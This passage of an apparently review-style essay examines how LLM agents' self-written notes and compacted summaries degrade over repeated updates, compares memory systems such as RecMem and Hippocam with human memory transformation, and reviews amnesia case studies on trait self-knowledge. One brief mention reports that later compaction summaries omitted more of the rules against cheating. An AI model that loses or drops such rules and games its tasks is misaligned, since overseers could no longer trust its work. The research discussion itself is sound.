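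Zhang and colleagues also had four models manage their own notes while working on the grid puzzles. The models ran in the coding agent OpenCode and could inspect, revise or delete any note. The table shows the share of 50 test puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Without notes | Best score, and when | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% at step 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% at step 64 | 48% |
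| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% at step 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% at step 128 | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. According to the paper's caption, every model fell to its original level or below, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished four puzzles above where it started. GPT-5.5 gained only one puzzle at its best and finished five below where it started.

Comparing a final score with the best earlier one also exaggerates the decline, because scores vary by chance and the highest of many is usually a lucky one. The same problem affects a test of seven published memory systems, including mem0 and LangMem. Each fell from its best score in at least one setting, but this measure can never show a gain. Large losses are more convincing, such as one system's 50-point drop with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps.

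The length of the notes doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers padded the prompt with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Editing old notes and building on them

To find out which part of streaming hurts performance, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. The model received 400 puzzles one at a time and had to write notes after each. Without any memory, it solved 38.6 percent of the test puzzles.

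| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit notes (the default) | 43.2% | The full streamed process |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% | Removes editing, but also deletion |
| Add and delete notes, with the earlier ones visible | 64.0% | Differs from the default only in the ban on editing |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% | Stops earlier notes from influencing new ones |
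| Keep the raw logs and write no notes | 76.6% | Removes note-writing altogether |

Banning edits added 20.8 points when the model could still delete notes, but only 6.8 when it couldn't, probably because bad notes stayed in the collection. Hiding the earlier notes added a further 20.0 points compared with only adding new ones. A model that can see a mistaken note may write the next one to match it, and such errors can build up over 400 updates.

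Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step. These figures alone barely support that, especially since the default's score varied by several points between runs and the paper gives no such range for the three restricted versions. The runs in which the model received eight puzzles at a time give the claim more support. In those runs, banning edits still raised the score by about 18 points, while hiding the earlier notes brought no improvement. Hiding the notes is also impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating notes it can't see. With eight puzzles per update, it wrote nearly five times as many notes, which eventually overflowed its context window.

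The last gap in the table, between 70.0 for the notes and 76.6 for the logs, may come from the difference between code and prose. The logs that scored 76.6 contained the solutions as program code, and logs in ordinary language scored 70.4, almost the same as the notes. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the gap to information that the model loses when it first writes a note.

The model solved about twice as many test puzzles with the logs as with no memory, although nobody had extracted a general rule from the logs. It could generalize from them while solving a puzzle, much as MINERVA 2 generalizes from stored traces at retrieval.

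Updating the notes less often also helped. With 32 puzzles per update, the default process reached 59.0 percent. A larger batch makes it easier to see which puzzles belong together and requires fewer rewrites of the notes.

### How the notes go wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe three failures: wrong grouping, lost conditions and overfitting.

Wrong grouping means the model draws one lesson from episodes that don't share a rule. In one run, the model went through 19 puzzles of all six types ten times and ended up with a single note, which was to find the largest frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. The model then had to solve a new puzzle by erasing every shape of one color. Its program passed all ten tests when it had no notes, but with the note, the program looked for shapes inside a frame and failed all ten. GPT-5.4 could tell the types apart when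 it was free to keep whole episodes, but it needed 568 examples before it had kept some of every type, and forced updates made it generalize long before that.

A note can also lose the condition that limits when it applies. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, one note lists a lighter, a fire or an oven as ways to change the state of a substance, which is useful for boiling water but not for freezing it. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, 21 of 38 notes eventually began with an instruction to light the target with a desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed one. Over 200 updates, the largest solver's successes fell from 41 to 22, compared with 19 without notes. Part of this loss may be due to a weak writer, because GPT-5.4 wrote the original notes but the weaker and much smaller GPT-5-nano did all the rewriting.

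Some of these notes can be repaired. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes lessons that help with tasks like the original one but do harm on slightly less similar tasks. Researchers inspected the failures and added explicit conditions for when to use the lessons, which made some of them safe and kept them useful. But the researchers relied on hindsight to write these conditions, which a working agent doesn't have.

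Overfitting occurs when the episodes are too similar. After many rounds with puzzles of one type, the model still solved the exact puzzles it had seen but did badly on simple variations. A note from ALFWorld has the same problem. It is about examining objects under a lamp, but it refers to a particular vase on a desk and ends with taking the vase from the desk, so it is little help to an agent that has to examine a CD on a shelf.

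In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web article about the experiments, Zhang suggests a common cause. Every update produces new text that is plausible given the old text, and the model treats this new text as fact at the next update. Specific details are the least predictable part, so they tend to disappear first. In one of Zhang's examples, the first version of a note about recoloring the largest shape mentioned "max size". After GPT-5-mini had rewritten it 50 times with the same puzzle, the note referred only to an unspecified numeric attribute. The explanation fits this example, but the experiments don't test it separately from the other possible causes.

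Editing can also change a note until its original evidence no longer supports it. ExpeL, another memory system, attaches votes to its notes. One ALFWorld note started with 28 votes and gave concrete advice about using one object to examine another. After 200 updates, it had 99 votes and opened with "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which applies to almost any task. ExpeL had counted edits as votes and kept the total when the content changed, so most of the apparent support was for earlier advice. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a study of deployed agents, describes a safer method, which counts how often the agent arrived at a lesson independently and keeps that count when notes are merged.

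A single bad note can considerably harm an agent's performance. In WebShop, one of eight notes advised turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, without explaining what made a product suitable. After the researchers removed it, GPT-5.4-mini's correct purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its page turns fell from 421 to 181. GPT-5-mini's correct purchases also rose, from 18 to 23. Each figure comes from a single run.

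### The case for general notes

Notes did better than logs in some of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 percent of the AppWorld tasks with ACE, a system that builds a playbook of advice, and 70 percent with the best set of logs. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76 percent with a version of ACE that received correct answers, and 73 percent with logs. These leads were three or four tasks out of 100. The logs had a larger lead in ALFWorld, and it held over four repetitions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 91 percent there with all the logs and 75 percent with ACE, the best of the note systems.

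The "logs" in these comparisons were summaries of single episodes. In AppWorld, for example, a model condensed each attempt into prose, which then stayed unchanged. Agents that kept the gist of each episode usually did at least as well as agents that merged many episodes into common advice, but this doesn't show that an agent needs every detail of its past.

The evidence is less clear on how well agents choose between keeping episodes and writing notes. The abstract reports that agents free to keep episodes doubled the accuracy of agents that had to write notes. But in the appendix's ten-run averages, agents with a free choice scored 49.0 against 43.2 for those that had to write notes when puzzles came one at a time, and 39.8 against 47.8 when puzzles came in groups of eight. In a separate test, nearly all of the solver's advantage came from the episodes the agent had kept, and the notes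 alone were no better than no memory.

Stored episodes can also mislead an agent. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested agents on physical tasks such as tightening a nut or putting a pen in a holder. In 41 of 93 failures, the agent reused movement coordinates stored from earlier attempts. On the nut task, it also reused them in all 14 successes, so a stored detail that works in one situation can fail in another that looks much the same.

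Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping everything isn't a permanent solution. Logs grow without limit, and an agent eventually has to generalize to apply what it has learned to new kinds of tasks. They recommend keeping the episodes as evidence and writing general notes selectively, after enough related episodes have accumulated.

### From task notes to an agent's own history

These experiments concern advice about how to do tasks. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such notes from compaction, so their percentages don't transfer directly.

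Compaction should be more vulnerable than the puzzle notes in some respects. A solver with a bad note still has the new puzzle's examples. The best prompt the researchers found told the solver to trust the examples over the notes, and it raised accuracy after ten streamed rounds from 47.9 to 66.3 percent. After compaction, according to *Slipstream* (2026), an agent works from the summary as though it were the history itself. Unless the agent opens the raw log, it has little to check the summary against. The puzzle notes also benefited because the correct solutions were provided again in every round, whereas a compacting agent normally reads its original messages only before the first summary.

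Other differences favor compaction. Wrongly merging unrelated episodes is less of a risk in a summary of one task than in notes that an agent carries from session to session. Developers can also train models to summarize, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models that relied on prompts. Salle and colleagues point out that Cursor trains its Composer model to summarize its own work as part of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks.

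The closest evidence on compaction itself comes from Salle and colleagues, who found that later summaries omitted more of the rules against cheating. Their finding is about omission, but the puzzle notes also gained false content, such as the rule about letter-like shapes. We still don't know how often repeated compaction adds made-up events or habits.

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that an agent's errors will grow faster than the number of compactions if it can't recover what it discarded, and stay level if it can. One approach designers have tried is to avoid summarizing summaries. *CliffCompaction* (2026) does this by keeping only material produced since the last compaction, so older information survives only if it is reflected in the agent's more recent work. This can be enough to continue a coding task, but an agent asked about its first day would usually have no information to answer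 from.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, describe Hippocam, an agent that repeatedly condenses its older history but keeps the original messages. Each summary links to the messages it replaced, and the agent can open them level by level until it has the detail it needs. Hippocam led or tied on seven of eight measures against six other systems, all running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so an agent can summarize its history repeatedly and still perform well. The comparison doesn't show how much keeping the originals helped, because Hippocam differs from the other systems in many ways.

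In the same study, by contrast, ACE's playbook raised success in ALFWorld from 78.4 to 97.8 percent and progress in ScienceWorld from 66.9 to 91.9 percent, so notes that a model keeps updating don't always deteriorate. But ACE scored only 22.5 percent on questions about the LoCoMo conversations, and zero on two other memory measures. These low scores were to be expected, because ACE collects strategies and isn't meant to record conversations. Notes can evidently make an agent much better at its tasks while being of little use for answering questions about what happened.

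## Whether compaction is the same kind of change as human memory transformation

Human memories and agents' summaries both end up with general statements in place of particular events, but similar results can have different causes. Two photo albums may lack pictures of the same holiday because damp ruined one set of prints and the owner of the other album threw them out. Knowing about the damp helps predict what else the first album has lost, but predicting what else is missing from the second requires knowing the owner's taste. Compaction and human memory transformation count as the same kind of change here if findings about people can predict what an agent will lose and how it could recover it, even if the agent has nothing like neurons.

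The table compares human memory with the simplest form of compaction, in which a model summarizes its history and continues from the summary. The description of human memory mainly follows trace transformation theory.

| Question | Human memory | Simple compaction |
|---|---|---|
| What does the general version come from? | Gist from one event, a schema from many | One reading of one history, however many events it contains |
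| Does the detailed version survive? | Sometimes, for years | Only if a raw log remains |
| Can a cue bring detail back? | Sometimes | Only if the agent opens the log |
| Does fit with prior knowledge affect what is absorbed? | Yes, and surprising events tend to keep more detail | No separate step checks for it |
| Whose schema shapes the result? | Largely one learned from the person's own past | The model's training and the developer's prompt |
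| Do format and location change? | Yes, partly different brain regions support each version | No, text becomes shorter text |

### When generalization happens

*Schematic memories develop quickly, but are not expressed unless necessary* defines a schema as drawing on several episodes and keeping none of their individual details. An agent's history may contain thirty test runs, and a summary that reduces them to "the tests are slow" meets this definition. The number of events therefore doesn't distinguish compaction from human memory transformation.

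Compaction and human memory transformation differ more clearly in their timing. For Du, the hard question is when a record of events should become general knowledge. In simple compaction, this depends on the token count. An agent that has seen one slow test and an agent that has seen thirty must both summarize when the context is nearly full, and either may write that the tests are slow. The passage of time doesn't change the summary, so an agent switched off for a month resumes with the one it had. In the picture experiments, by contrast, people remembered more generally after 28 days of ordinary life.

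### Surviving detail and cues

A person's schema can grow without displacing memories of the events it came from. According to *To update or to create?*, the hippocampus may keep supporting the details of each event, which stay latent until a cue is strong enough to retrieve them.

An agent's developer decides whether the detail survives. OpenHands and Codex CLI keep it, but Aider does not. Rombaut found that Codex CLI writes its sessions to an append-only file, and that OpenHands inserts markers into its log that specify which parts to condense when the program prepares the model's input. Colaco and Lahjouji call a design reversible if it keeps a raw record that the agent can retrieve. If the summary overwrites that record, any mistake the model makes about what matters becomes permanent.

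Even a complete log differs from a latent memory, because an agent has to decide to search it. A song can bring back the lemon cake to someone who wasn't trying to remember the party, but an agent has little reason to search its log unless the summary seems incomplete. This may be part of why a saved copy of the history didn't raise scores in Salle and colleagues' tests.

### What shapes the general version

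*To update or to create?* describes an experiment by Bonasia and colleagues in which people watched film clips and recalled them a week later. People made many errors about everyday scenes, such as a family having dinner, but stayed accurate about odd ones, such as a woman squeezing cheese. But fit with prior knowledge doesn't fully determine whether a memory keeps its details. When people in Audrain and McAndrews' experiment remembered an object's exact background, their hippocampal activity reflected specific details whether or not the object fitted that background.

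Simple compaction has no step that compares events with existing knowledge and singles out the surprising ones. The model selects what seems necessary for the rest of the task. It may keep a surprising error message because the repair depends on it, but drop a surprising remark by the user that has no bearing on the remaining work. The compaction studies described so far didn't vary how expected each item was, so they can't show whether surprise makes an item more likely to be kept.

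The knowledge that guides the summary also comes mostly from outside the agent's own past. An agent's summaries are well organized even in its first hour of work, because the model learned from other people's text what a software repair involves and the developer supplied the headings. People also take schemas from books and from each other, but their own experiences keep changing those schemas. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay the same however long the agent works. Two agents running on the same model may therefore make the same mistakes even when their pasts differ.

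Human memories also change in form. Moscovitch and Gilboa start from the principle that when the brain's version of a memory changes, what the person remembers changes too, and vice versa. Detailed and general memories depend on partly different brain regions, so brain damage can remove one kind and spare the other. Compaction, by contrast, produces text that the same model processes in the same way as the original. An agent could lose its record of events and keep its general knowledge only if it stored the two separately.

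### RecMem, which waits for a topic to recur

Some agents do have separate memory stores outside the context window. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generalizes only when a topic comes up repeatedly.

1. RecMem saves every exchange, meaning a user's message and the reply, word for word. It also saves the time and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings.
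2. If a new exchange is similar enough to an existing narrative, a model merges it into that narrative, and the new version replaces the old one.
3. Otherwise, RecMem looks for similar exchanges in the raw store. If it finds enough of them (five for casual conversation, four for longer, task-oriented work), a model arranges them by time and writes a new narrative.
4. The model then rereads these exchanges and extracts lasting facts that the narrative omitted. Each fact becomes a separate entry.

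In the paper's example, a user asks about a birthday cake for their sister, Mia, and later returns to the subject. The narrative records that the user is planning the order and that the assistant recommended a way to avoid allergens. Mia's peanut allergy is recorded separately as a fact.

On the LoCoMo dialogues, RecMem with GPT-4.1-mini answered 81.1 percent of questions correctly. The best of three rival memory systems reached 68.8 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini given the whole dialogue reached 84.2 percent. RecMem used about 193,000 tokens per dialogue to build its memory, while mem0 used 1.5 million. On much longer conversations, RecMem scored 76.8 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for the model given the full text.

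Dai and colleagues then removed one store at a time.

| Stores available | Accuracy on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Raw exchanges, narratives and facts | 81.10% |
| No narratives | 79.94% |
| No facts | 70.58% |
| No raw exchanges | 51.88% |

These tests resemble studies of brain damage, and a patient without a hippocampus would also do badly on questions about past conversations. But RecMem does badly without its raw exchanges because anything that never recurred is stored only in them. In complementary learning systems theory, which Dai and colleagues cite as an inspiration, the fast store gradually trains the slow one. In RecMem, the raw store remains the main memory and the general stores supplement it.

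The narratives, which a model keeps rewriting in place, directly add only about one percentage point to the score. They also help the model find missing facts. When the system answered from raw exchanges and facts alone, it scored 79.9 percent if the model had used narratives to extract the facts and 74.2 percent if it hadn't.

RecMem does control what becomes general, but it selects information by how often it recurs. A person may remember a single surprising event for years, whereas RecMem could overlook a safety instruction given only once, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The instruction would stay in the raw store and not reach the others. RecMem would probably also merge "Mia is allergic to peanuts" and "Mia can eat peanuts after all" into the same narrative because they are close in topic, even though they conflict. People tend to keep more of the detail when something contradicts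 what they know.

RecMem uses cues more like a person does. It compares each question with everything in its stores and fetches the ten most similar exchanges, along with five narratives and ten facts. The agent can therefore recover a detail without first suspecting that it is missing.

### Hippocam, which retells its past more coarsely

Zeng and colleagues based part of Hippocam on Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory. Three helper models work alongside the main agent. The first tracks the agent's current task and judges when it has succeeded or failed. The second then replaces the messages from that task with a first-person account of the results, the evidence and any instructive failures. As these accounts accumulate, the third merges the older ones and divides their content into a narrative of what the agent did and a list of things that turned out to be true.

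At each merge, the prompt instructs the helper to retell the old narrative in less detail, first dropping the steps and later absorbing the outcomes into the account of the larger undertaking. The helper must carry the list forward with its identifying details, although it may combine or revise items. The original messages remain underneath in a tree, so merging doesn't erase them.

In one run in the simulated household ALFWorld, the agent put away a remote control. The first summary included where the agent put it, a later one only listed the task among others completed, and eventually the narrative no longer contained its details. Meanwhile, a lesson about using a desk lamp came to be supported by examples with several kinds of object, and then the list of objects was dropped while the lesson remained. In a person, the first change would look like detail fading to gist, and the second like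 the growth of a schema.

Hippocam scored 77.6 percent on LoCoMo, ten points more than the next best system, and 86.6 percent on questions about time. It was less reliable when facts changed. On questions that required combining several updated facts, its accuracy fell from 97 percent with 6,000 tokens of input to 77 percent with 32,000 and 41 percent with 64,000. Some failures occurred because a merge lost an update, and others because the agent chose an outdated value even though it still had the evidence. The main agent's prompt nevertheless instructs it to treat condensed memory as no less certain than a result it has just obtained.

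Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed.

| Part removed | Test | Complete system | Without the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to select material by its purpose | Several tasks interleaved | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| Merging of older accounts | Choosing among 50 software tools | 78.7% | 65.7% |
| Merging of older accounts | Household tasks | 97.8% | 100.0% |
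| Ability to open the originals | Updated facts, 64,000 tokens | 41.0% | 27.0% |

The last comparison is the cleanest, because both versions answered from the same stored memory. The version with access to the originals answered 14 more questions out of 100 correctly. Salle and colleagues' agents gained nothing from a saved history, but they were continuing technical projects whose files were still on disk. The questions in this comparison were about particular facts.

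The other results are harder to interpret. Without merging, Hippocam cut off old text when space ran short, so the test compares merging old text with losing it. The household tasks hardly needed the tree, since an ordinary summary also gave 100 percent success in a related test, though it took a few more actions. Each figure comes from a single run, and the 23-point difference for interleaved tasks wasn't statistically significant.

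*Use and Disuse* takes its title from the idea that experience grows more useful when the agent draws on it and fades when it doesn't. The data on knowledge support only the first part. Zeng and colleagues followed items in the knowledge list from one merge to the next, 3,086 times in all, as the agent chose software tools. If the agent had correctly used the tool that an item described, the item gained information 28.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for items without detected use. But 95.8 percent of the items without detected use stayed the same, and almost none disappeared. The narrative does fade, because the prompt requires it at every merge, whereas people's memories lose detail without any such instruction.

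### Facts that a program computes from a log

*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to consolidate episodes without a language model. Suppose a robot fails three times to pick up a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. It records every attempt in a log that it can add to but not edit. A program groups the attempts by skill, object and surroundings, counts the successes, and writes a database row with a recommended force of 25 newtons and a confidence of 0.83, based on 15 observations.

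The row identifies the rule version that produced it and the latest supporting event. The program also logs which events it processed in each run, so an engineer can trace the recommendation back to the attempts. The note about date formats lacked this provenance.

Because the program only counts events, their order doesn't matter. When Qin and colleagues shuffled 1,000 records, the program produced the same fact. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where a language model wrote the notes, the same experiences could lead to quite different notes depending on their order and grouping.

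Qin and colleagues used a simulation with two kinds of object to test whether such facts are useful. The robot had succeeded with 80 percent of the glass cups and 20 percent of the unknown objects. Without memory, it attempted all 1,000 grasps in a run, and about 498 failed. With the recorded success rates, it attempted 544, and about 110 failed. The paper reports an average reduction of 79.8 percent in failed attempts. By the same figures, however, the robot made about 68 fewer successful grasps, because it gave up on the unknown objects. When the robot treated every recorded skill as fully reliable, failures didn't fall, so the benefit came from the success rates.

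The method works only with events that have clear categories and outcomes. It can't derive a lesson such as "move more slowly when the operator calls a cup fragile". It also gives old observations as much weight as recent ones. Qin and colleagues considered using a language model to write more flexible facts but postponed it, partly because two runs over the same events could produce different ones. They have no results from working robots yet.

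The "identity" in the paper's title is a cryptographic fingerprint of the robot's certified settings. The fingerprint doesn't include the facts the robot learns, so new facts can't change it, although they can change what the robot does.

| | RecMem | Hippocam | Qin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the general version | Several similar exchanges | Finished work, merged repeatedly | Counts over matching events |
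| Surviving detail | Every exchange | Every original message | Every logged event |
| How detail returns | A similar question retrieves it | The agent opens a reference | Someone traces the fact through the log |
| What controls absorption | Recurrence and similar topics | Relevance to the current purpose | Matching categories |
| Source of the schema | Training and prompts | Training and prompts, with lessons from past work | Categories that programmers chose |
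| Change of format | Text in three stores | Text in one tree | Events become database rows |

### Similar errors from different processes

Summaries can lead to errors that closely resemble human ones. Tirmazi and colleagues' model accepted web addresses that weren't on its list but were typical of it, much as people in the picture experiments accepted new pictures with a familiar meaning. Zeng and colleagues describe a version of Hippocam without its purpose-based instructions, which reduced most of a restaurant menu to categories and number ranges. The agent then ordered a dish that wasn't on the menu, an error similar to that of the party guest who "remembers" singing.

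General memories also help both people and agents decide what to do next. Both can lose detail through repetition. Recalling pictures favors their meaning over their appearance, and an agent's later summaries omit more rules than its earlier ones.

These similarities would follow from almost any process that leaves only a general description. A person or model that knows only what kinds of address were on a list has to judge a new address by how typical it is, whether the details faded over a month or were deleted a second ago. The shared errors are therefore good evidence that general memories have similar uses and limits in people and models, but weak evidence that they form in the same way.

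Other evidence points to different processes. At the moment of compaction, the model still has the whole history in its context, and one sentence in the prompt can change what survives, as Kyrkewood's instruction about dates did. People can try to memorize dates as events happen, but a month later they can't choose to keep dates they have already forgotten. Repetition also works differently, since recalling a picture may leave the older memory in place, while a new summary replaces the last one. Developers can avoid some of the damage this causes by banning edits, as Zhang and colleagues did.

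Compaction arguably resembles human memory transformation only superficially, because a summary contains no trace of the original to revive, has no gate for surprising events, and relies on a schema learned from someone else's data. All three differences apply when the summary overwrites the history. But the argument about traces assumes that people keep them, which Barry and Maguire dispute. If they are right, people rebuild distant events much as a model might elaborate on its summary. The argument about gating is also uncertain, because researchers haven't confirmed the brain mechanism that SLIMM proposes for gating.

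The borrowed schema is a more certain difference because it doesn't depend on which theory of old memories is correct. But developers can limit the schema's influence. For example, Hippocam's prompts forbid the helpers from adding conclusions the agent hadn't reached, and Qin and colleagues' program can only count what is in the log.

### A verdict for each design

When a summary replaces the only record of an episode, compaction resembles human memory transformation mainly in its outcome. Research on gist can suggest which errors to test for, such as accepting a detail as real because it is typical. Findings about reminders and delay don't carry over, because a reminder can't recover detail that no longer exists anywhere, and the summary doesn't change while the agent is idle.

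RecMem is closest to Hintzman's MINERVA 2, which keeps individual traces and in which a question activates similar ones. Research on how cues retrieve events may therefore be a useful guide to RecMem's behavior. RecMem's narratives look more like human generalizations, but they are its most dispensable part.

Hippocam is closest to the structure that trace transformation theory describes, because detailed, coarser and general versions of the same work coexist, and the agent can move from a general version to a detailed one. The process is less similar, because Hippocam's narratives lose detail in response to instructions, and the agent recovers that detail only when it decides to look for it.

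Qin and colleagues' method is the least like human memory because it forms general knowledge from many events without losing the details of any of them. The café regular can describe very few of the lunches behind the belief that service is slow at noon, but an engineer can look up all fifteen grasps behind the 25-newton figure, unless the system has pruned the log to save space.

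## Case reports of people who know themselves without remembering events

Some people with amnesia can't describe a single event from their lives. Psychologists have asked a few of them what they are like and compared their answers with descriptions by relatives, partners and caregivers. Most of these patients described themselves consistently. Some of their descriptions were also accurate, but others matched only what the person had been like before an illness or injury.

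### Two models of how people judge their own traits

People could judge whether they are kind in two ways. In the computational model, they retrieve memories of their own behavior, such as helping a neighbor move or ignoring a request for money, and judge how well these match the idea of kindness. In the abstraction model, they retrieve a trait summary, a stored generalization such as "I am kind" that they formed earlier from such events. The computational model resembles Hintzman's MINERVA 2, which also generalizes only at retrieval.

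The psychologists Stanley Klein and Judith Loftus first compared the two models in healthy people. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* (Klein, 2013) explains the reasoning. If people must activate memories of kind acts to judge whether they are kind, making that judgment should help them recall a kind act faster afterward, and recalling a kind act first should speed up the judgment. In more than a dozen studies, Klein, Loftus and their colleagues usually found neither effect, which favored the abstraction model. The effects did appear in some situations where that model predicted them, so the method could detect activated memories when people used them.

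Healthy people have both summaries and memories of events, however, and they may retrieve events in ways that reaction times don't reveal. Patients who can't recall events offer a better test. Amnesia should make self-ratings less consistent or less accurate if judging a trait requires recalling events, but not if people use summaries.

Researchers usually have a patient complete the same questionnaire twice, then compare the answers with ratings by someone who knows the patient well. They need these ratings because people can be consistently wrong about themselves. The patient's answers and the other person's ratings can also agree simply because both people prefer flattering words, so some researchers check for that.

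### W.J.'s self-ratings during and after amnesia

Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, describe W.J., an 18-year-old student who had a concussion after a fall in her second quarter at college. Five days later, she couldn't recall any event from the previous six or seven months, roughly her whole time at college. She knew which classes she had taken and the names of her teachers and friends, but couldn't remember any occasion in class or with a friend. The researchers read her 24 cue words, such as "lonely" and "car", and for each, asked her to recall a related event from the last six months. She recalled none, while three healthy students responded to 96 percent of the cues.

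W.J. then rated how well each of 80 trait words had described her since she came to college, from "not at all" to "definitely". Four weeks later, after she had recovered her memory of events before the fall, she rated herself again. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correspondence and 0 is none. For two healthy women who had started college at the same time, it was 0.78. The ratings W.J. gave during her amnesia also correlated at 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for the control couples.

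Flattery alone doesn't explain this agreement, because W.J. accepted 19 undesirable traits, such as "boring" and "undependable", and rejected eight desirable ones, such as "sociable" and "polite".

But W.J. still remembered some events from high school, so when she rated herself at college, she might have been describing the person she was in high school. To test this, the researchers had also asked her during the amnesia to rate her high-school self. Those ratings correlated at 0.53 with her later ratings of herself at college, compared with 0.74 for the college ratings she made during the amnesia. The difference was significant on a one-sided test. W.J. therefore seems to have known something about herself at college that hadn't been true of her in high school, although she couldn't remember anything that had happened at college.

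With a correlation of 0.53, knowledge of her high-school self could also have produced much of the agreement. Klein and colleagues concede that older memories may have contributed and that the trait words may have reminded her of events that the other cue words had not.

### K.C. and D.B., who could recall no events

Older memories are less of a problem with a patient who can't recall events from any part of life. In *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002) therefore point to K.C., whom Endel Tulving had studied. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, a motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of K.C.'s hippocampus on both sides. He couldn't remember anything he had ever done, but he kept most of the general knowledge he had learned before the accident. Tulving twice asked him to judge himself on a list of trait words, and 78 percent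 of his answers were the same both times. His answers matched his mother's answers about him 73 percent of the time. These percentages aren't comparable with W.J.'s correlations, because even random answers would match for some of the words.

K.C. had also become rather reserved after the accident, though he and others described his earlier self as thrill-seeking and extroverted. In *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016) note that his self-ratings matched his mother's view of his present personality, not his past one. He was therefore not just repeating a summary he had formed before 1981. Tulving concluded that K.C. had updated his general knowledge about himself, although he could remember none of the behavior that knowledge was based on.

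D.B. was a 78-year-old man whose heart stopped while he was playing basketball, which deprived his brain of oxygen. He couldn't recall a real event for any of 24 cue words. He responded to six, but his family judged these answers to be false memories made from fragments of his distant past. Unlike K.C., he had also lost a good deal of general knowledge. He correctly answered 42 percent of factual questions about his own life, compared with 92 percent for two healthy people of about his age. He also thought explorers from Great Britain had discovered America around 1812.

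Klein and colleagues expected this wider damage to impair D.B.'s knowledge of his traits too, but they found no sign that it had. He rated himself on 60 traits twice, a week apart, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.69. His self-ratings correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him. The figures for the healthy pair and their children were similar, at 0.74 and 0.62. D.B.'s self-ratings correlated at an average of only 0.30 with the other two children's ratings of their own parents, so his daughter's ratings described him in particular and not just a likeable parent.

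D.B. found most of the memory tests upsetting but seemed to enjoy this one. He explained some of his ratings with general remarks, such as "I always try to be considerate to others", but never cited an event.

He was much worse at describing his daughter. His ratings of her correlated 0.23 with her ratings of herself, compared with 0.61 for the healthy parents. Klein and colleagues suggest that knowledge of one's own traits may be separate from other general knowledge, including knowledge of other people's traits. But D.B. may instead have judged himself by a method that doesn't work for other people.

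### Stable self-ratings that are out of date

K.R., a 76-year-old former school counselor with advanced Alzheimer's disease, described her own personality very consistently, but her description didn't fit her current personality. She scored 9 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function, couldn't name a pencil, and sometimes believed that her late husband was alive. *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* (Klein, Cosmides and Costabile, 2003) reports that she rated herself on the same list of traits twice, two weeks apart, with a correlation of 0.86. Yet her ratings agreed little with her daughter's ratings of her, and not at all with those of her caregiver at the assisted living facility. Both were good judges of other people, so poor judgment doesn't explain the mismatch.

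K.R.'s family said her personality had changed dramatically during the illness, but she seemed unaware of the change. The researchers therefore asked her daughter and son-in-law to rate her personality as it had been before the illness. Both sets of ratings agreed well with K.R.'s ratings of herself. She had apparently kept an accurate summary of her earlier personality but been unable to update it.

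K.R. could also describe her daughter's traits, and her ratings correlated at 0.65 with her daughter's self-ratings. But she couldn't describe her caregiver, although she had known him for two and a half years. Two healthy residents of about her age, who had known him about as long, described him well. K.R. had therefore kept what she once knew about people's traits, including her own, but had trouble learning anything new about them.

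*Who Are You?* reports similar results in seven people with severe anterograde amnesia, an inability to form lasting new memories, after damage to their medial temporal lobes. They completed the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, repeatedly over a year. Their self-ratings stayed stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The differences were smaller when caregivers rated the patients as they had been before the injury. The researchers conclude that people can maintain a stable sense of self without forming new memories of facts and events, but may need such memories to update it.

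| Patient | Agreement between the patient's own ratings | Agreement with others' ratings of the patient now | Agreement with others' ratings of the patient before the illness or injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| W.J. | 0.74 | 0.65 (boyfriend) | Not tested |
| D.B. | 0.69 | 0.64 (daughter) | Not tested |
| K.C. | 78% | 73% (mother) | Poorer than for the present |
| K.R. | 0.86 | 0.31 (daughter), -0.11 (caregiver) | 0.59 (daughter), 0.79 (son-in-law) |
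| Seven patients | Stable over a year | Differed from caregivers | Closer than for the present |

The last column calls for some caution because it relies on the memories of caregivers and relatives. They may remember someone more kindly after an illness or injury, and most healthy people also see themselves favorably. If the patient and the caregiver or relative both gave flattering descriptions, the two would agree more closely, even if the patient had no detailed knowledge of an earlier self. The study of D.B. included a check for this kind of agreement, but the report on K.R. does not.

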